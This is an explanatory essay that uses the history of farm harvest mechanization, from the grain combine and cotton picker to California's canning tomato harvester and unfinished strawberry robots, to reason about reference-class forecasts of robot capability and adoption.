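# What the history of farm mechanization implies for forecasts of robot capability

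## How can farm history help forecast robots?

Farms have mechanized the harvest of different crops at very different speeds. In California, machines harvested less than 1 percent of processing tomatoes (those grown for canning and paste) in 1962 and almost all of them by 1969, according to the US Department of Agriculture study *Adjusting to Higher Labor Costs* (Calvin, Martin and Simnitt, 2022).

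Strawberries, by contrast, are still picked by hand in California, which grows roughly 90 percent of the US crop. Delbridge and Zukoff (2023) put the workforce at 50,000 to 60,000 people a year and the harvest at about a third of the total cost of production, so a working machine would be worth a great deal. Companies have been trying to develop one since at least 2011, when the berry producer Driscoll's invested in a robotic picker (Ag Alert, 2024). In October 2026, *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* (Dorn, 2026) described a farm in Essex, England, where robots helped protect the strawberry plants but still could not pick as fast as people.

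The gap between the two crops is relevant to forecasting embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a robot. Embodied AI is supposed to take over jobs such as cleaning, cooking and stocking shelves, but there is no long record of robots doing those jobs to help us estimate when. Farming does have a long record, because engineers have spent a century trying to build machines for one crop after another, and for many of those crops we now know whether they succeeded.

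### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can help forecast it. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across those cases. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out this reasoning in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense. They separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely mainly on singular information even when they have little of it.

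The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when many of their past projects ran late. It happens partly because several unlikely mishaps may together make a delay likely. A building is late if the materials are late, the workers strike, or the weather turns bad. With ten independent hazards, each with a one-in-ten chance, a project encounters at least one about 65 percent of the time. The developer of a harvest robot faces similar risks, such as mud, glare, or a gripper that fails in the second week of the season, and will tend to think about them one at a time.

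Their remedy comes down to three steps. The forecaster chooses a class, then finds the spread of outcomes in it, meaning the average and how far cases fall on either side. Only after that does the forecaster adjust for what is special about the new case, and by less than intuition suggests:

forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between estimates of this kind and what later happened. The forecaster should give the class average if ρ is zero and the estimate itself if ρ is one. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The publisher would pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives a rough ρ of 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

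A similar formula gives the width of the range around the forecast. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). With ρ at 0.4, that makes it only 8 percent narrower. Somebody who knows a fair amount about one robot should therefore still quote a range almost as wide as the whole class has shown, though people who have seen a robot in a video usually talk as if the range were narrower.

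Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, later promoted it as a cure for bad forecasts of cost and demand. He blamed those forecasts on optimism and on "strategic misrepresentation", meaning planners skewing the numbers to win approval. Forecasts based on how comparable projects actually performed avoid both problems. Robotics companies that are raising money have reason to be optimistic and to skew their numbers, so the method suits their forecasts well.

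### The trouble with choosing the class

The standard objection is that the choice of reference class can decide the answer. Suppose we want to forecast when machines will pick most strawberries. If the class is all fruit and vegetable harvesters, it includes the canning tomato as well as Michigan's tart cherries for processing, which switched to machine harvesting in the 1960s. If the class is machines that must pick some of the crop and leave the rest unharmed, it includes asparagus, where attempts to build such a harvester have failed. A strawberry robot belongs to both classes, and their base rates support opposite forecasts.

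Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that it affects other interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines probability as a frequency. These include the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief, so a forecaster who calls the number a hunch still faces the problem. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large number of simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one, such as a forecast of when capable robots will arrive.

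Kahneman and Tversky described a trade-off in choosing which past cases to forecast from. A broad class gives a better estimate of the spread of outcomes, but its members may have little in common with the new case. The members of a narrow class are more comparable, but there are few of them, and the new case may fall outside their range. They found the choice especially hard for novel products, which look unlike one another, and suggested comparing them on a different quantity. For example, development projects in different technologies are much easier to compare by percentage cost overrun than by cost. The same approach should work for harvest machines. A tomato harvester and a berry-picking robot share few parts, but they can be compared by the gap between the date each was promised and the date it arrived, if it has arrived.

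Some people think no reference class will do when the event is new enough. In a 2005 exchange about when AI would arrive, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that no past situations were similar enough, because the method needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons do not need to meet so strict a condition, and proposed a class made up of past occasions when someone predicted an event and called it unlike anything before. Hanson is right that the condition is too strict, since it would also rule out most forecasts about films and buildings. But his class illustrates the objection above, because it groups cases by what people said about them, and a sceptic of his conclusion could group them some other way.

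Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021). People were using "outside view", the popular name for this style of reasoning, to describe so many habits of thought that he wanted them to drop the phrase and say exactly what they were doing. For farm machines, that means naming the crops in the reference class, explaining why they are there, and checking whether a second class gives the same answer.

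### Why crops are a candidate

Farm work shares some features with the jobs people want robots to do. It is physical, and it happens outdoors in unpredictable settings, which Calvin and colleagues give as a reason the remaining hand tasks are hard to mechanize. The objects vary too. Strawberries ripen unevenly, bruise easily, grow low to the ground and hide under leaves, according to ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*. Like dishes in a sink, no two are in quite the same position.

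Crops also make a better comparison than a random collection of inventions, because many of them drew on the same labor market but were mechanized to different degrees. Most workers on US crop farms were born in Mexico, and in a federal survey from 2016 to 2018, about 36 percent of crop workers outside the guest-worker program had no legal authorization to work. From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero program supplied US farms with seasonal Mexican workers under a series of agreements between the two countries. It ended just before machines took over the tomato harvest. Today's guest-worker program, H-2A, provides visas for seasonal jobs on farms that cannot find enough domestic workers. These farms must pay at least the Adverse Effect Wage Rate, an hourly minimum that the government sets to keep guest workers from lowering local pay.

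In the economic theory of induced innovation, the scarcity and high cost of an input such as labor lead inventors to look for ways to use less of it. But scarce labor alone would have pushed tomato and strawberry farming in the same direction. The difference between them must come at least partly from the plants, the machines or the prices, and a forecaster can look for it there.

### Kinds of machine, harvest and market

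Mechanization replaces muscle, while automation uses sensors and computers to replace human perception and judgment. Calvin and colleagues use "mechanization" to mean both for simplicity, but a forecast about robots needs to distinguish them, because a strong machine may be unable to tell a ripe fruit from a green one. Mechanical aids, such as platforms that raise and lower apple pickers so that they don't need ladders, make hand workers faster without replacing them.

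A selective harvest requires more judgment than a once-over harvest. In a once-over harvest, the machine takes the whole crop in a single pass, ripe or not, and often destroys the plant. Workers or sorting machines later throw out the bad produce, and the grower loses that part of the yield. In a selective harvest, pickers go through the field repeatedly, taking only what is ripe and leaving the rest. California's strawberry crews return to the same plants every three or four days. A selective machine has to find each fruit, judge whether it is ripe and remove it without damaging the fruit around it, within what *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "a narrow window of maturity".

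How a crop can be harvested also depends on who buys it. Processors buy produce for canning, drying, juicing or crushing, and bruises hardly matter to them because the factory stabilizes the fruit almost at once. The fresh market sells produce whole, so bruises cost money. Michigan's cherry processors could use shake-and-catch harvesters, which jolt a tree and collect whatever falls, but fresh-market apples need individual handling, according to *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026).

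Canning tomatoes are harvested in a single pass for processing, while strawberries for fresh sale are picked selectively. Because these crops differ in both harvest method and market, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more for mechanization. Finding out would require comparing more crops.

The list of what a selective machine must do brings to mind Moravec's paradox, the idea that what people find easy is hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to give computers adult-level reasoning than a one-year-old's perception and movement.

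General-purpose robots also need transfer, the ability to handle objects, places or tasks that were absent from their training. A household robot could hardly manage without it, but a tomato harvester has little use for it because it works on one crop, in rows that growers planted to suit the machine. Old farm machines are therefore a weak guide to transfer, whichever crops a forecaster chooses to study.

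### What a machine can do, and whether farms buy it

Forecasts of robots often confuse capability with adoption. Capability is what a machine can do in a real field, including how fast it picks and how much it misses or damages. Adoption is whether farms use it. Florida's orange harvest shows the difference. Between 1997 and 2005, the state's citrus department spent about $10 million, raised by taxing growers' fruit, on mechanical harvesting, and the program produced a working shake-and-catch system for juice oranges. When Calvin and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody in Florida was using it. It suited only early and mid-season fruit, and after a disease spread through the groves, growers did not want a machine shaking their trees.

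The strawberry robots of 2022 are a less settled case. That July, the Los Angeles Times' *California's strawberry fields may not be forever. Could robots help?* (2022) reported that machines from the startup Tortuga were approaching human picking rates in a California field, with 95 percent accuracy by the company's count. The grower paying for the work backed up the claim, though human crews still followed for a periodic cleanup pick. Despite these results, Ag Alert found in early 2024 that robots in the state's strawberry industry remained few, and Walt Duflock of Western Growers, a produce trade association, called fully automated harvesting "far away". By September 2026, more than 400 companies were working on crop robots, according to Monterey County NOW's *Crop robotics is growing fast*, but many of the American ones had stalled before reaching scale.

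Growers can have good reasons not to buy a capable machine. If hail ruins the crop, they don't have to pay pickers, but they still have to pay for a machine they bought. Growers can also bring in guest workers, or lose the market to imports, as happened with asparagus, where imports made up 98 percent of the US supply by 2017–19. A crop can therefore stop being a US hand-harvest problem without a machine, and a tally of successes and failures has to decide how to count such crops.

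Capability and adoption have separate timelines. Development time is the number of years from the first serious attempt at a machine to one that works on commercial farms. Diffusion time is the number of years from the first commercial machine to its use on most of the crop. The well-known seven years for tomatoes, from 1962 to 1969, are almost entirely diffusion time. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, had already been breeding suitable plants in the 1950s, so applying the seven years to a new robot assumes that the equivalent work is done. For fresh strawberries, development has taken fifteen years and is still unfinished, even counting only from Driscoll's investment in 2011.

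## How long did successful farm machines take?

Some successful farm machines took a few years to develop, but the cotton picker took almost a century. Two inventors in Memphis patented a cotton harvester in 1850, and no company made pickers in quantity for sale until 1948. Fifteen years of unfinished work on a strawberry robot is short by comparison. The table gives the dates for five harvesters that took over their crops.

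| Machine | First serious attempt or patent | First commercial machine | Machines harvest most of the crop | Development time | Diffusion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain combine | 1836 | about 1860 | by 1946 | about 24 years | up to 86 years |
| Cotton picker | 1850 | 1948 | 1967 | 98 years | 19 years |
| Sugar beet harvester (California) | about 1931 | 1943 | about 1945 | about 12 years | about 2 years |
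| Canning tomato harvester (California) | early 1950s | about 1962 | 1969 | about 10 years | 7 years |
| Tart cherry shaker (eastern states) | 1956 | about 1960 | 1967 | about 4 years | 7 years |

The starting dates are the least reliable numbers here. Researchers in Michigan and New York began serious work on shaking cherries from the tree in 1956, but an inventor had patented a mechanical tree shaker in 1927, and counting from that patent would make the development time 33 years instead of four. The beet and tomato dates mark the start of university programs that worked on the crop as well as the machine. The finishing dates are not consistent either. In 1967 machines picked 90 percent of American cotton but only 40 to 50 percent of the eastern cherry crop.

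### Reapers, combines and tractors

Grain was the first big crop to be mechanized. In 1833 Obed Hussey patented a reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cuts standing grain, and Cyrus McCormick patented his own a year later. Farms that used reapers needed suitable animals. In a sample of 628 Illinois farmers from 1860, reaper owners kept an average of 5.9 horses and mules and 0.43 working oxen. Their ratio of horses to oxen was twice that of farms in the area generally.

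A reaper only cut the grain, so workers still had to tie it into sheaves, stand the sheaves up in the field and feed them into a separate threshing machine. A combine cuts and threshes in one trip. The first came from Michigan in 1836. An early machine was shipped from Michigan to California, where it harvested 600 acres of wheat. In 1856 faulty lubrication started a fire that burned both the machine and the field. Within a few years several California companies were building combines, but farmers in the winter wheat belt did not accept them until the 1920s. Michigan's farmers did not adopt them until about 1936, a century after the invention. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) reports that 90 percent of small-grain acreage was harvested by machine in 1946. That figure presumably counts only combines, since including older grain-cutting machines would bring it close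 to 100 percent.

Many later harvesters relied on the tractor. In 1910 American farms had about 24 million draft animals and almost no tractors. The Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, appeared in 1917. The Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor that could cultivate row crops such as corn and cotton, followed in 1924. By 1960 tractors had almost completely replaced the animals. The first successful cotton picker was mounted on a Farmall, so for part of the 98 years it took to develop, nobody had a good vehicle to mount it on.

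### A century of failed cotton pickers

Cotton bolls, the tufts of fiber and seed in their husks, do not all ripen at once, so hand pickers went over a field several times. A machine that did the same had to avoid damaging plants that still had unopened bolls. It also had to leave the leaves and stems behind, because this "trash" discolored the cotton and lowered its price.

Gas Engine Magazine's *The History of Cotton Strippers* describes an 1850 patent for a cotton harvester with picking cylinders and disks on horizontal shafts, which its inventors expected to widen to cover several rows. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 cotton harvester patents over the following century. Few of the machines reached a field. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* recounts that Peter Haring of Goliad, Texas, worked on one through much of the 1890s,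 and the McCormick company agreed to test it. After four or five runs down a single row, the technicians could not tell whether it had picked anything. Angus Campbell of Chicago built his first picker in 1889 and went south every year for two decades to test improvements, but the cotton it picked was still too dirty.

Campbell had nonetheless found the right mechanism, the spindle. A spindle is a rod that pokes into an open boll and spins, so that the fibers wind around it and the cotton pulls free. A doffer, which works like a large comb, then strips the cotton off the rod, and a stream of air carries it away. The spindle leaves closed bolls on the plant for the next pass, because they have no loose fiber to catch. In robotics terms, the cotton picker mechanized a selective job but did not automate it, because it did not have to detect which bolls were open or decide which to pick. A strawberry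 picker can't separate ripe from unripe fruit this way, because a green berry is as easy to grab as a red one.

Barbed spindles gripped cotton well but did not release it, while smooth spindles released it easily but had trouble picking it up. International Harvester began working on the problem in 1922 and first tried to avoid using spindles. Its chief engineer on the project, Clarence Hagen, built a suction machine with four hoses, each operated by one man. In September 1924, near Dallas, he raced it against one experienced field hand. After an hour the field hand was more than 50 yards ahead, and his cotton was cleaner. Management blamed the hose operators and decided that a practical machine would have to work without them. Hagen went back to spindles, using patents the company had bought from Campbell, and found that they became gummed up with sap, dirt and fiber, which had to be scraped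 off with a pocket knife.

### The stripper, which takes everything

Stripping was an easier way to harvest cotton by machine than picking. A stripper pulls everything off the plant in one pass. Patents on strippers go back as far as those on mechanical pickers, but the version that caught on came from farmers. In 1926 growers on the southern plains of Texas had planted heavily, the price of cotton collapsed, and workers to pick it were scarce. Some growers fitted a wagon bed with a row of long wooden or steel teeth and had horses or mules drag it along the rows, combing the bolls off the stalks. Improved gins, which separate fiber from seed, then removed the hulls and leaves.

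According to Grove and Heinicke, mechanical strippers harvested 55.8 percent of the cotton crop in Texas and 62.4 percent in Oklahoma in 1960–64, but 1.3 percent in Arkansas, where mechanized farms mostly used pickers. Texas farmers still stripped 85 percent of their cotton at the end of the century.

Cotton strippers and pickers offer a better comparison of once-over and selective harvesting than tomatoes and strawberries do, because the crop and the market are the same. Plains farmers built a usable stripper from lumber and pulled it with horses, while the picker needed decades of paid engineering. The comparison is still imperfect because growing conditions differed. On the plains, the plants dried until they were brittle and the bolls snapped off easily, and the weather discouraged repeated picking. In the humid Mississippi Delta, a stripper would have had to harvest greener plants.

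### The Rust brothers

John Rust, a Texan who had picked cotton as a child and learned mechanical drafting by correspondence, solved the problem of releasing picked cotton in 1927. He remembered that cotton wet with morning dew used to stick to his fingers. He licked a nail, twirled it in absorbent cotton and found that a wet, smooth rod would pick up the fiber. He filed for a patent in 1928 and received it in 1933.

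Rust and his brother Mack, an engineer, tested their machine on ten cotton stalks, each with ten tufts, mounted on a plank. It picked 97 of the 100 tufts but did far worse in a real field, a gap familiar from robot demonstrations. By 1931 it could pick a full bale, 500 pounds, in a day. In 1933, at an experiment station in Stoneville, Mississippi, an improved model picked at a rate of 2,500 pounds a day. In August 1936 it gathered 400 pounds in an hour there, which *Time* compared to four days' work for an average hand.

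The national press covered the 1936 trial. Southern newspapers and politicians feared that the machine would put millions of field hands out of work during the Depression, and one Mississippi paper called for it to be sunk in the river. The Rusts shared some of this concern and proposed to lease their pickers only to growers who would pay a minimum wage, limit working hours and use no child labor, but planters rejected the terms.

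The Rust brothers' company promised 500 cotton pickers for the 1937 season, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)*, but it had no money to build them and the machine was not ready. It knocked cotton to the ground, left bits of leaf and stem in what it did pick, and needed constant attention from mechanics. The brothers built some demonstration models and sold two to the Soviet Union. By 1940, nine years after the machine first picked a bale in a day, they were selling their shop equipment to stay solvent. John Rust said later, "I knew my machine wasn't commercially feasible."

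### International Harvester gets there

Hagen had seen Rust's patent application and tried wet spindles himself. He found that water also kept the spindles from gumming up. The stock market crash stopped his work before he could build the 20 experimental machines he planned, and the work resumed only as the Depression eased. In 1940 he mounted the picker on the back of a tractor and drove the tractor in reverse, so that the spindles reached each plant before the rest of the machine could knock off the cotton. He kept the barbs that Rust had given up and relied on the water to keep them clean.

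After the 1942 season the company's chairman announced that the machine was ready. The company had spent $5.25 million on it over two decades, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas. Steel was short during the war, and in 1943 the War Production Board turned down the company's request to build a picker factory. Its plant in Memphis opened in April 1948, though the encyclopedia gives 1947. John Deere followed with its own plant, and Rust became rich when two other manufacturers produced pickers using his patents.

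Development ended in 1942 or 1948, depending on what counts as a commercial machine, but the starting date matters far more. Counting from the 1850 patent gives 98 years. International Harvester's effort, which had engineers, a budget and yearly field tests, took 26 years from 1922, including several lost to the Depression and the war. The shorter figure is probably the better comparison for a forecast about robots, because well-funded companies are building them.

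### Sixteen years from 10 percent to 90

Once farmers could buy cotton harvesters, they adopted them quickly. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, found that machines harvested 10 percent of American cotton by 1951 and 90 percent about 16 years later. By 1969 the share was 96 percent, according to an International Harvester manager quoted by Invention & Technology. The climb from 10 to 90 percent took 41 years on average in a survey of 265 technologies that Heinicke and Grove cite.

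The machines spread from west to east.

| Region | Year machines passed 10 percent | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| West (California, Arizona, New Mexico) | 1951 | 11 |
| Delta (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri) | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast (Alabama, Georgia, the Carolinas, Tennessee) | 1960 | 9 |

Costs explain a good part of this order. In 1949, by Grove and Heinicke's estimates, a western grower could expect to pay 6.9 cents to harvest a pound of cotton by machine and 13.1 cents by hand, in 1960 prices. In the Southeast the machine cost slightly more than hand picking, 11.1 cents against 10.7, and did not become reliably cheaper until about 1961. Western fields were large and flat and yielded almost twice as much cotton per acre as southeastern ones. Less rain at harvest also let a picker run four times as many hours in a season. The Southeast started last but then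 mechanized fastest, probably because growers elsewhere had already worked out how to use the machine.

### What had to change around the picker

In the Delta, however, machine picking was already cheaper than hand picking in 1949, at 9.4 cents a pound against 11.8. Some big plantations with money and good information still waited. The Hopson plantation in Clarksdale, Mississippi, picked all its cotton with experimental machines from 1944, but Lee Wilson and Company, which farmed 50,000 acres in Arkansas, did not start machine picking until the late 1950s.

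Weeds were the main reason the South was slow to adopt the mechanical cotton picker. Cotton in the humid South needed workers with hoes to thin the seedlings and chop out weeds, and until the late 1950s no machine or chemical did this as well. A planter who bought a picker would still have needed those workers for hoeing, and they were also there at harvest. Growers could burn weeds with tractor-mounted flamethrowers, but only once the cotton stems had grown bark thick enough to survive the flames, and by then the weeds were up as well. Effective herbicides arrived in the mid-1950s. One kind, applied at planting, held weeds back for about a month, and another killed those that came up later. Western growers had less of this problem because they farmed dry ground with few weeds.

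Leaves were a second obstacle. A spindle moving through a green plant collects leaves along with cotton, so growers sprayed defoliants to make the plants drop their leaves before picking. In the West, where growers could not count on a hard frost to remove the leaves, defoliants had the same effect.

Machine-picked cotton reached the gin with more trash and moisture than hand-picked cotton. A gin without the equipment to clean it could turn a load away, and the farmer then paid to haul it somewhere else. According to Farm Collector, gin manufacturers added dryers, cleaners and air ducts that moved the cotton from the wagon to the press, until the cotton reaching the saws was as clean as hand-picked cotton.

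Public money paid for much of this work. In 1946 Congress funded a Cotton Mechanization Project to adapt the whole process, from the plant to the gin, to the mechanical picker. Two years earlier, a Mississippi plantation had grown and harvested a crop with no hand labor, and eight mechanical pickers had brought in 62 bales in a single day. Machines did not pick 90 percent of the national crop until more than twenty years after that harvest.

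The labor contract may have been the last obstacle. A sharecropping family worked a plot for the year in return for part of the crop, so the planter did not hire harvest labor separately and could not easily save on it by buying a machine. Warren Whatley, an economic historian, argued in 1985 that share tenancy had held back mechanization in the South. Heinicke and Grove think his argument applies mainly to the machine's invention, and that southern customs did little to slow its adoption. They point out that the Delta and the Southeast had much the same schools, racial laws and plantation habits, yet the Southeast reached 10 percent of the crop seven years after the Delta, which reached it only two years after the West. But the comparison depends on the threshold, since at 20 percent both lags are about four years. The better evidence for their view is that the Southeast needed only nine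 years to adopt the machine once it paid there, because planters too attached to old ways to buy one would probably have taken longer.

### Did the machine push workers out?

Millions of people, many of them Black southerners, left the cotton fields in these years. Economists disagree about whether the mechanical picker drove them out or better-paid work elsewhere drew them away and left growers in need of a machine. A forecaster trying to predict how quickly a machine will spread should watch its price if falling machine costs drove this change, or wages in other jobs if workers were leaving anyway.

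*The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) jointly estimated the supply of and demand for pickers in 12 states. It attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to rising wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. *The Second Great Emancipation* (Holley, 2000) applied the same approach to different data and attributed about 60 percent to outside wages and 40 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. In Holley's account of the Delta, the workers left first and the machines followed.

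Grove and Heinicke studied the same 12 states from 1949 to 1964. They included transport, housing and recruitment in the cost of hand picking, which earlier studies had not done, and accounted for the price of cotton and two federal programs that cut cotton acreage. They concluded that cheaper machines explained half or more of the decline in hand-picked cotton, and outside wages at most 26 percent. One of the programs, the Soil Bank, paid growers to take land out of cotton. In the four years it operated, it alone reduced hand picking by about one and a half times the usual annual decline.

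Part of the disagreement is about what the percentages measure. Peterson and Kislev compared only two causes, so their 79 percent is a share of the decline those two causes produced. When Grove and Heinicke set up their own model the same way, they got a similar split of about three to one, but outside wages explained only 26 percent of the whole decline and machines 10 percent. That version leaves cotton yields out of growers' demand for pickers, which is odd because a heavier crop needs more picking. Their other three versions put the machines' share between 47 and 65 percent.

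The periods also differ. Peterson and Kislev's begins in 1930, 18 years before pickers were available in quantity, so they had to estimate the price of machine harvesting for those years from what farmers paid to have wheat harvested. That period includes the Second World War, when factories and the army clearly pulled workers off the land. The pull was quite possibly stronger before 1948 and the push stronger afterward.

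Wages are the best evidence on the later period. If workers had been leaving faster than machines could replace them, growers would have had to pay more to keep the rest. Instead, the piece rate for picking fell by 31 percent after inflation between 1949 and 1964. The Invention & Technology account says wages stayed steady through the 1950s and infers that there was no glut of labor. Both can be true if the rate held steady in dollars while prices rose, but workers on that rate were still getting poorer. *'Somos Amantes Del Trabajo'*, a paper on cotton labor in the Delta, reports that growers there said they were short of hands and brought in more than 300,000 Mexican guest workers between 1948 and 1964. Cheaper machines and imported workers would both have kept picking wages down, so wages alone are not enough to separate their effects. On balance, Grove and Heinicke have the stronger case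 for the years when the machine was on sale, though the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 10 to 65 percent depending on the choice of equations.

The timing of displacement also varied by region. In the West, until 1953, the machines picked only the extra cotton that growers were planting, and hand pickers kept their work. Heinicke and Grove found that most of the displacement in the South came after 1959, more than a decade after the Memphis factory opened. Someone looking for mass displacement in the mid-1950s could easily have concluded that the picker would not cause it.

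### How widely the times vary

Across the five harvesters, development took from about four years to 98, and diffusion from about two years to as many as 86. The medians are about 12 and 7 years, but with only five cases and such loose starting dates, these are only rough guides. Machines that took longer to develop did not always spread more slowly. The cotton picker took longer to develop than any other machine in the table but took over most of its crop within two decades, while the combine went on sale fairly soon but took most of a century to reach the rest of the country. A forecaster who adds a typical development time to a typical diffusion time should therefore give a separate range for each.

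How quickly farmers adopted a machine seems to have depended heavily on whether the other things it relied on were ready. California's sugar beet growers switched to a crude harvester during the Second World War because seed suppliers offered seed that needed less thinning and factories agreed to accept badly trimmed beets. Delta cotton planters had a good machine available but waited for herbicides. Household robots may face a delay like the cotton planters' if homes and insurers need to change before the robots are much use.

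The larger problem is that all five machines in the table succeeded. In 1940 the cotton picker had ninety years of failure behind it and its best-known inventor was going broke, so a table of successful machines drawn up that year would have left it out. Crops that people still pick by hand are missing for the same reason. They don't yet have a successful machine, and some may never get one. Leaving them out makes the typical development time look shorter than it is and omits the failures, which a robot forecaster most needs to know about. The table can suggest how long development took when it succeeded, but estimating the odds of success requires including the missing crops.

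## How did changing the plant make machines possible?

California's canning tomato growers switched from hand to machine picking in seven years, but a plant breeder had started adapting the tomato for machines two decades earlier. In the 1950s the vines kept growing and setting fruit all season, so ripe and green tomatoes hung on the same plant. Crews went through each field three to six times to pick the ripe ones (Runsten and LeVeen, *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*, 1981). Picking 75 tons in a day took 30 efficient workers (Miyao and Hartsough, *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California*, 2010).

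A machine that copied those crews would have had to pick only the ripe tomatoes, and engineers in the 1950s had no practical way to build one. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, instead bred a tomato that ripened nearly all at once, so a machine could harvest the whole crop in one pass.

### Twenty years on the plant, twelve on the machine

Jack Hanna, a vegetable crops researcher at Davis, began breeding tomatoes for machine harvest in 1942, according to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*, though other accounts put the start a few years later. He selected for determinate vines, which stop growing at a certain size and set their fruit within a short period. The fruit also had to come off the vine easily and be firm enough to withstand the machine. Some of the new varieties were oblong, which reduced rolling and bruising, according to The Henry Ford museum's *Mechanizing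 the Tomato Harvest*. Calvin and colleagues add that oblong tomatoes could better bear the weight of a deep load on top of them.

In 1949 Hanna showed his progress to the university's agricultural engineers, and Coby Lorenzen's group designed a harvester. The engineers concluded that the plant would have to change much more before a machine could handle it, and breeding took up most of the next ten years. The machine also had to separate the fruit from the cut vines, a problem that Steven Sluka, another Davis engineer, solved in the late 1950s with a vine separator.

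Biology was probably not the only cause of the delay. Growers had plenty of guest workers in the 1950s, and most growers saw the harvester as futuristic. Their association gave Hanna only small grants, such as $1,000 in 1956. *Harvesting canning tomatoes* (MacGillivray, Zahara and Clemente, 1959) studied ways to save labor until an economical machine was ready. That same year, as Congress debated whether to end the Bracero program, the growers paid for a "crash program" and the engineers put a prototype in the field. More money earlier might have shortened the wait, though breeders can grow only a limited number of tomato generations a year.

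The team tested its improved harvester on Lester Heringer's farm in Chico, and Heringer persuaded the Blackwelder Manufacturing Company to produce it. Blackwelder showed a commercial model in 1960. In 1961, 25 machines picked about half of one percent of California's crop, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), and Blackwelder was recommending that growers plant VF145, one of Hanna's varieties, for use with the machines.

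When commercial use began in earnest in 1962, the plant had been in development for 20 years and the machine for 12 or 13. The ten-year development time counted from the early 1950s therefore leaves out most of Hanna's first decade of breeding.

*What it Takes to Successfully Introduce Mechanization of Harvest*, a University of California Agriculture and Natural Resources article for berry growers, argues that there is no precedent for a machine that picks like a person in fields laid out for people. The cotton picker comes closest, but it too needed changes in the fields and the gins.

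### What the harvester did

The early harvester cut the plants at soil level, lifted them, and shook the fruit off the vines, which fell back onto the field. Conveyor belts carried the tomatoes past about a dozen workers who rode on the machine and threw out green or blemished fruit, clods of dirt and, as de la Peña (2013) notes, the occasional snake or mouse. The rest went into bins on a trailer that moved alongside. One of these machines could harvest 75 tons in a ten-hour day, as much as the 30 hand pickers, with fewer than half the people.

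A hand picker judges the ripeness of every tomato on the vine. With the harvester, the grower decides once, for the whole field, when to cut. This worked because Hanna had bred the plants so that most of the fruit was ripe on the same day. Growers in the 1960s mechanized the harvest without automating it, since sorters still had to judge the loose tomatoes as they passed on a belt. A sorter who made a mistake lost one tomato, whereas a machine that tore at the vine in a selective harvest could have spoiled later pickings too.

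The early machines' performance depended heavily on the plant. Runsten and LeVeen report that the first machine-harvestable varieties were not tough enough, and did not ripen evenly enough, to prevent large losses. Average yields fell from 21.0 tons an acre in 1964 to 17.1 in 1967, while the machines' share of the crop rose from 3.5 to 80 percent. Weather also affects yields, so the machines may not explain the whole drop. Breeders solved the toughness and ripening problems only after 1970, and from then until 1975 yields were between 22.3 and 25.3 tons an acre.

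A warehouse owner can change the boxes and shelves to suit a robot, but a household robot has to handle whatever dishes the family owns, unless the family is willing to buy new ones. The quick switch to machine harvesting of tomatoes is therefore a better guide for warehouse robots than for household robots.

### Fields, loads and canneries

Growers also had to redesign their fields. A harvester loses time whenever it turns, so rows had to be at least 600 feet long, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). The land also had to be flat and well graded, with room for the machine to turn at the ends. Growers learned new ways to irrigate, prepare the ground and control weeds, which matter more when a blade cuts everything at soil level. Some added a night shift. Before the harvester, many farmers grew a few acres of tomatoes among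 other crops. The average canning tomato farm expanded from 91 acres in 1956 to 362 in 1976.

Loads also grew, from 50-pound boxes to bins that held over 1,000 pounds and eventually to 12.5-ton tubs that ride on highway trailers. Growers therefore had more to lose in disputes over quality. At $80 a ton, a grower loses $2 if the cannery rejects a box and $1,000 if it rejects a tub. The State of California opened testing stations, which it later privatized, to grade random samples from each load. Calvin and colleagues think that disputes between growers and canners could otherwise have slowed mechanization.

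Canners could have stopped the tomato harvester. Almost all canning tomatoes were grown under contracts that specified the seed, so no grower could switch to a machine variety without the canner's consent. To accept machine-picked fruit, canners had to rebuild their receiving lines for bulk containers and do more washing and sorting. Some paid extra for machine-harvested tomatoes to encourage the change, while others tried to pay less. Once the major canners had accepted the new fruit, some bought harvesters and leased them to their growers.

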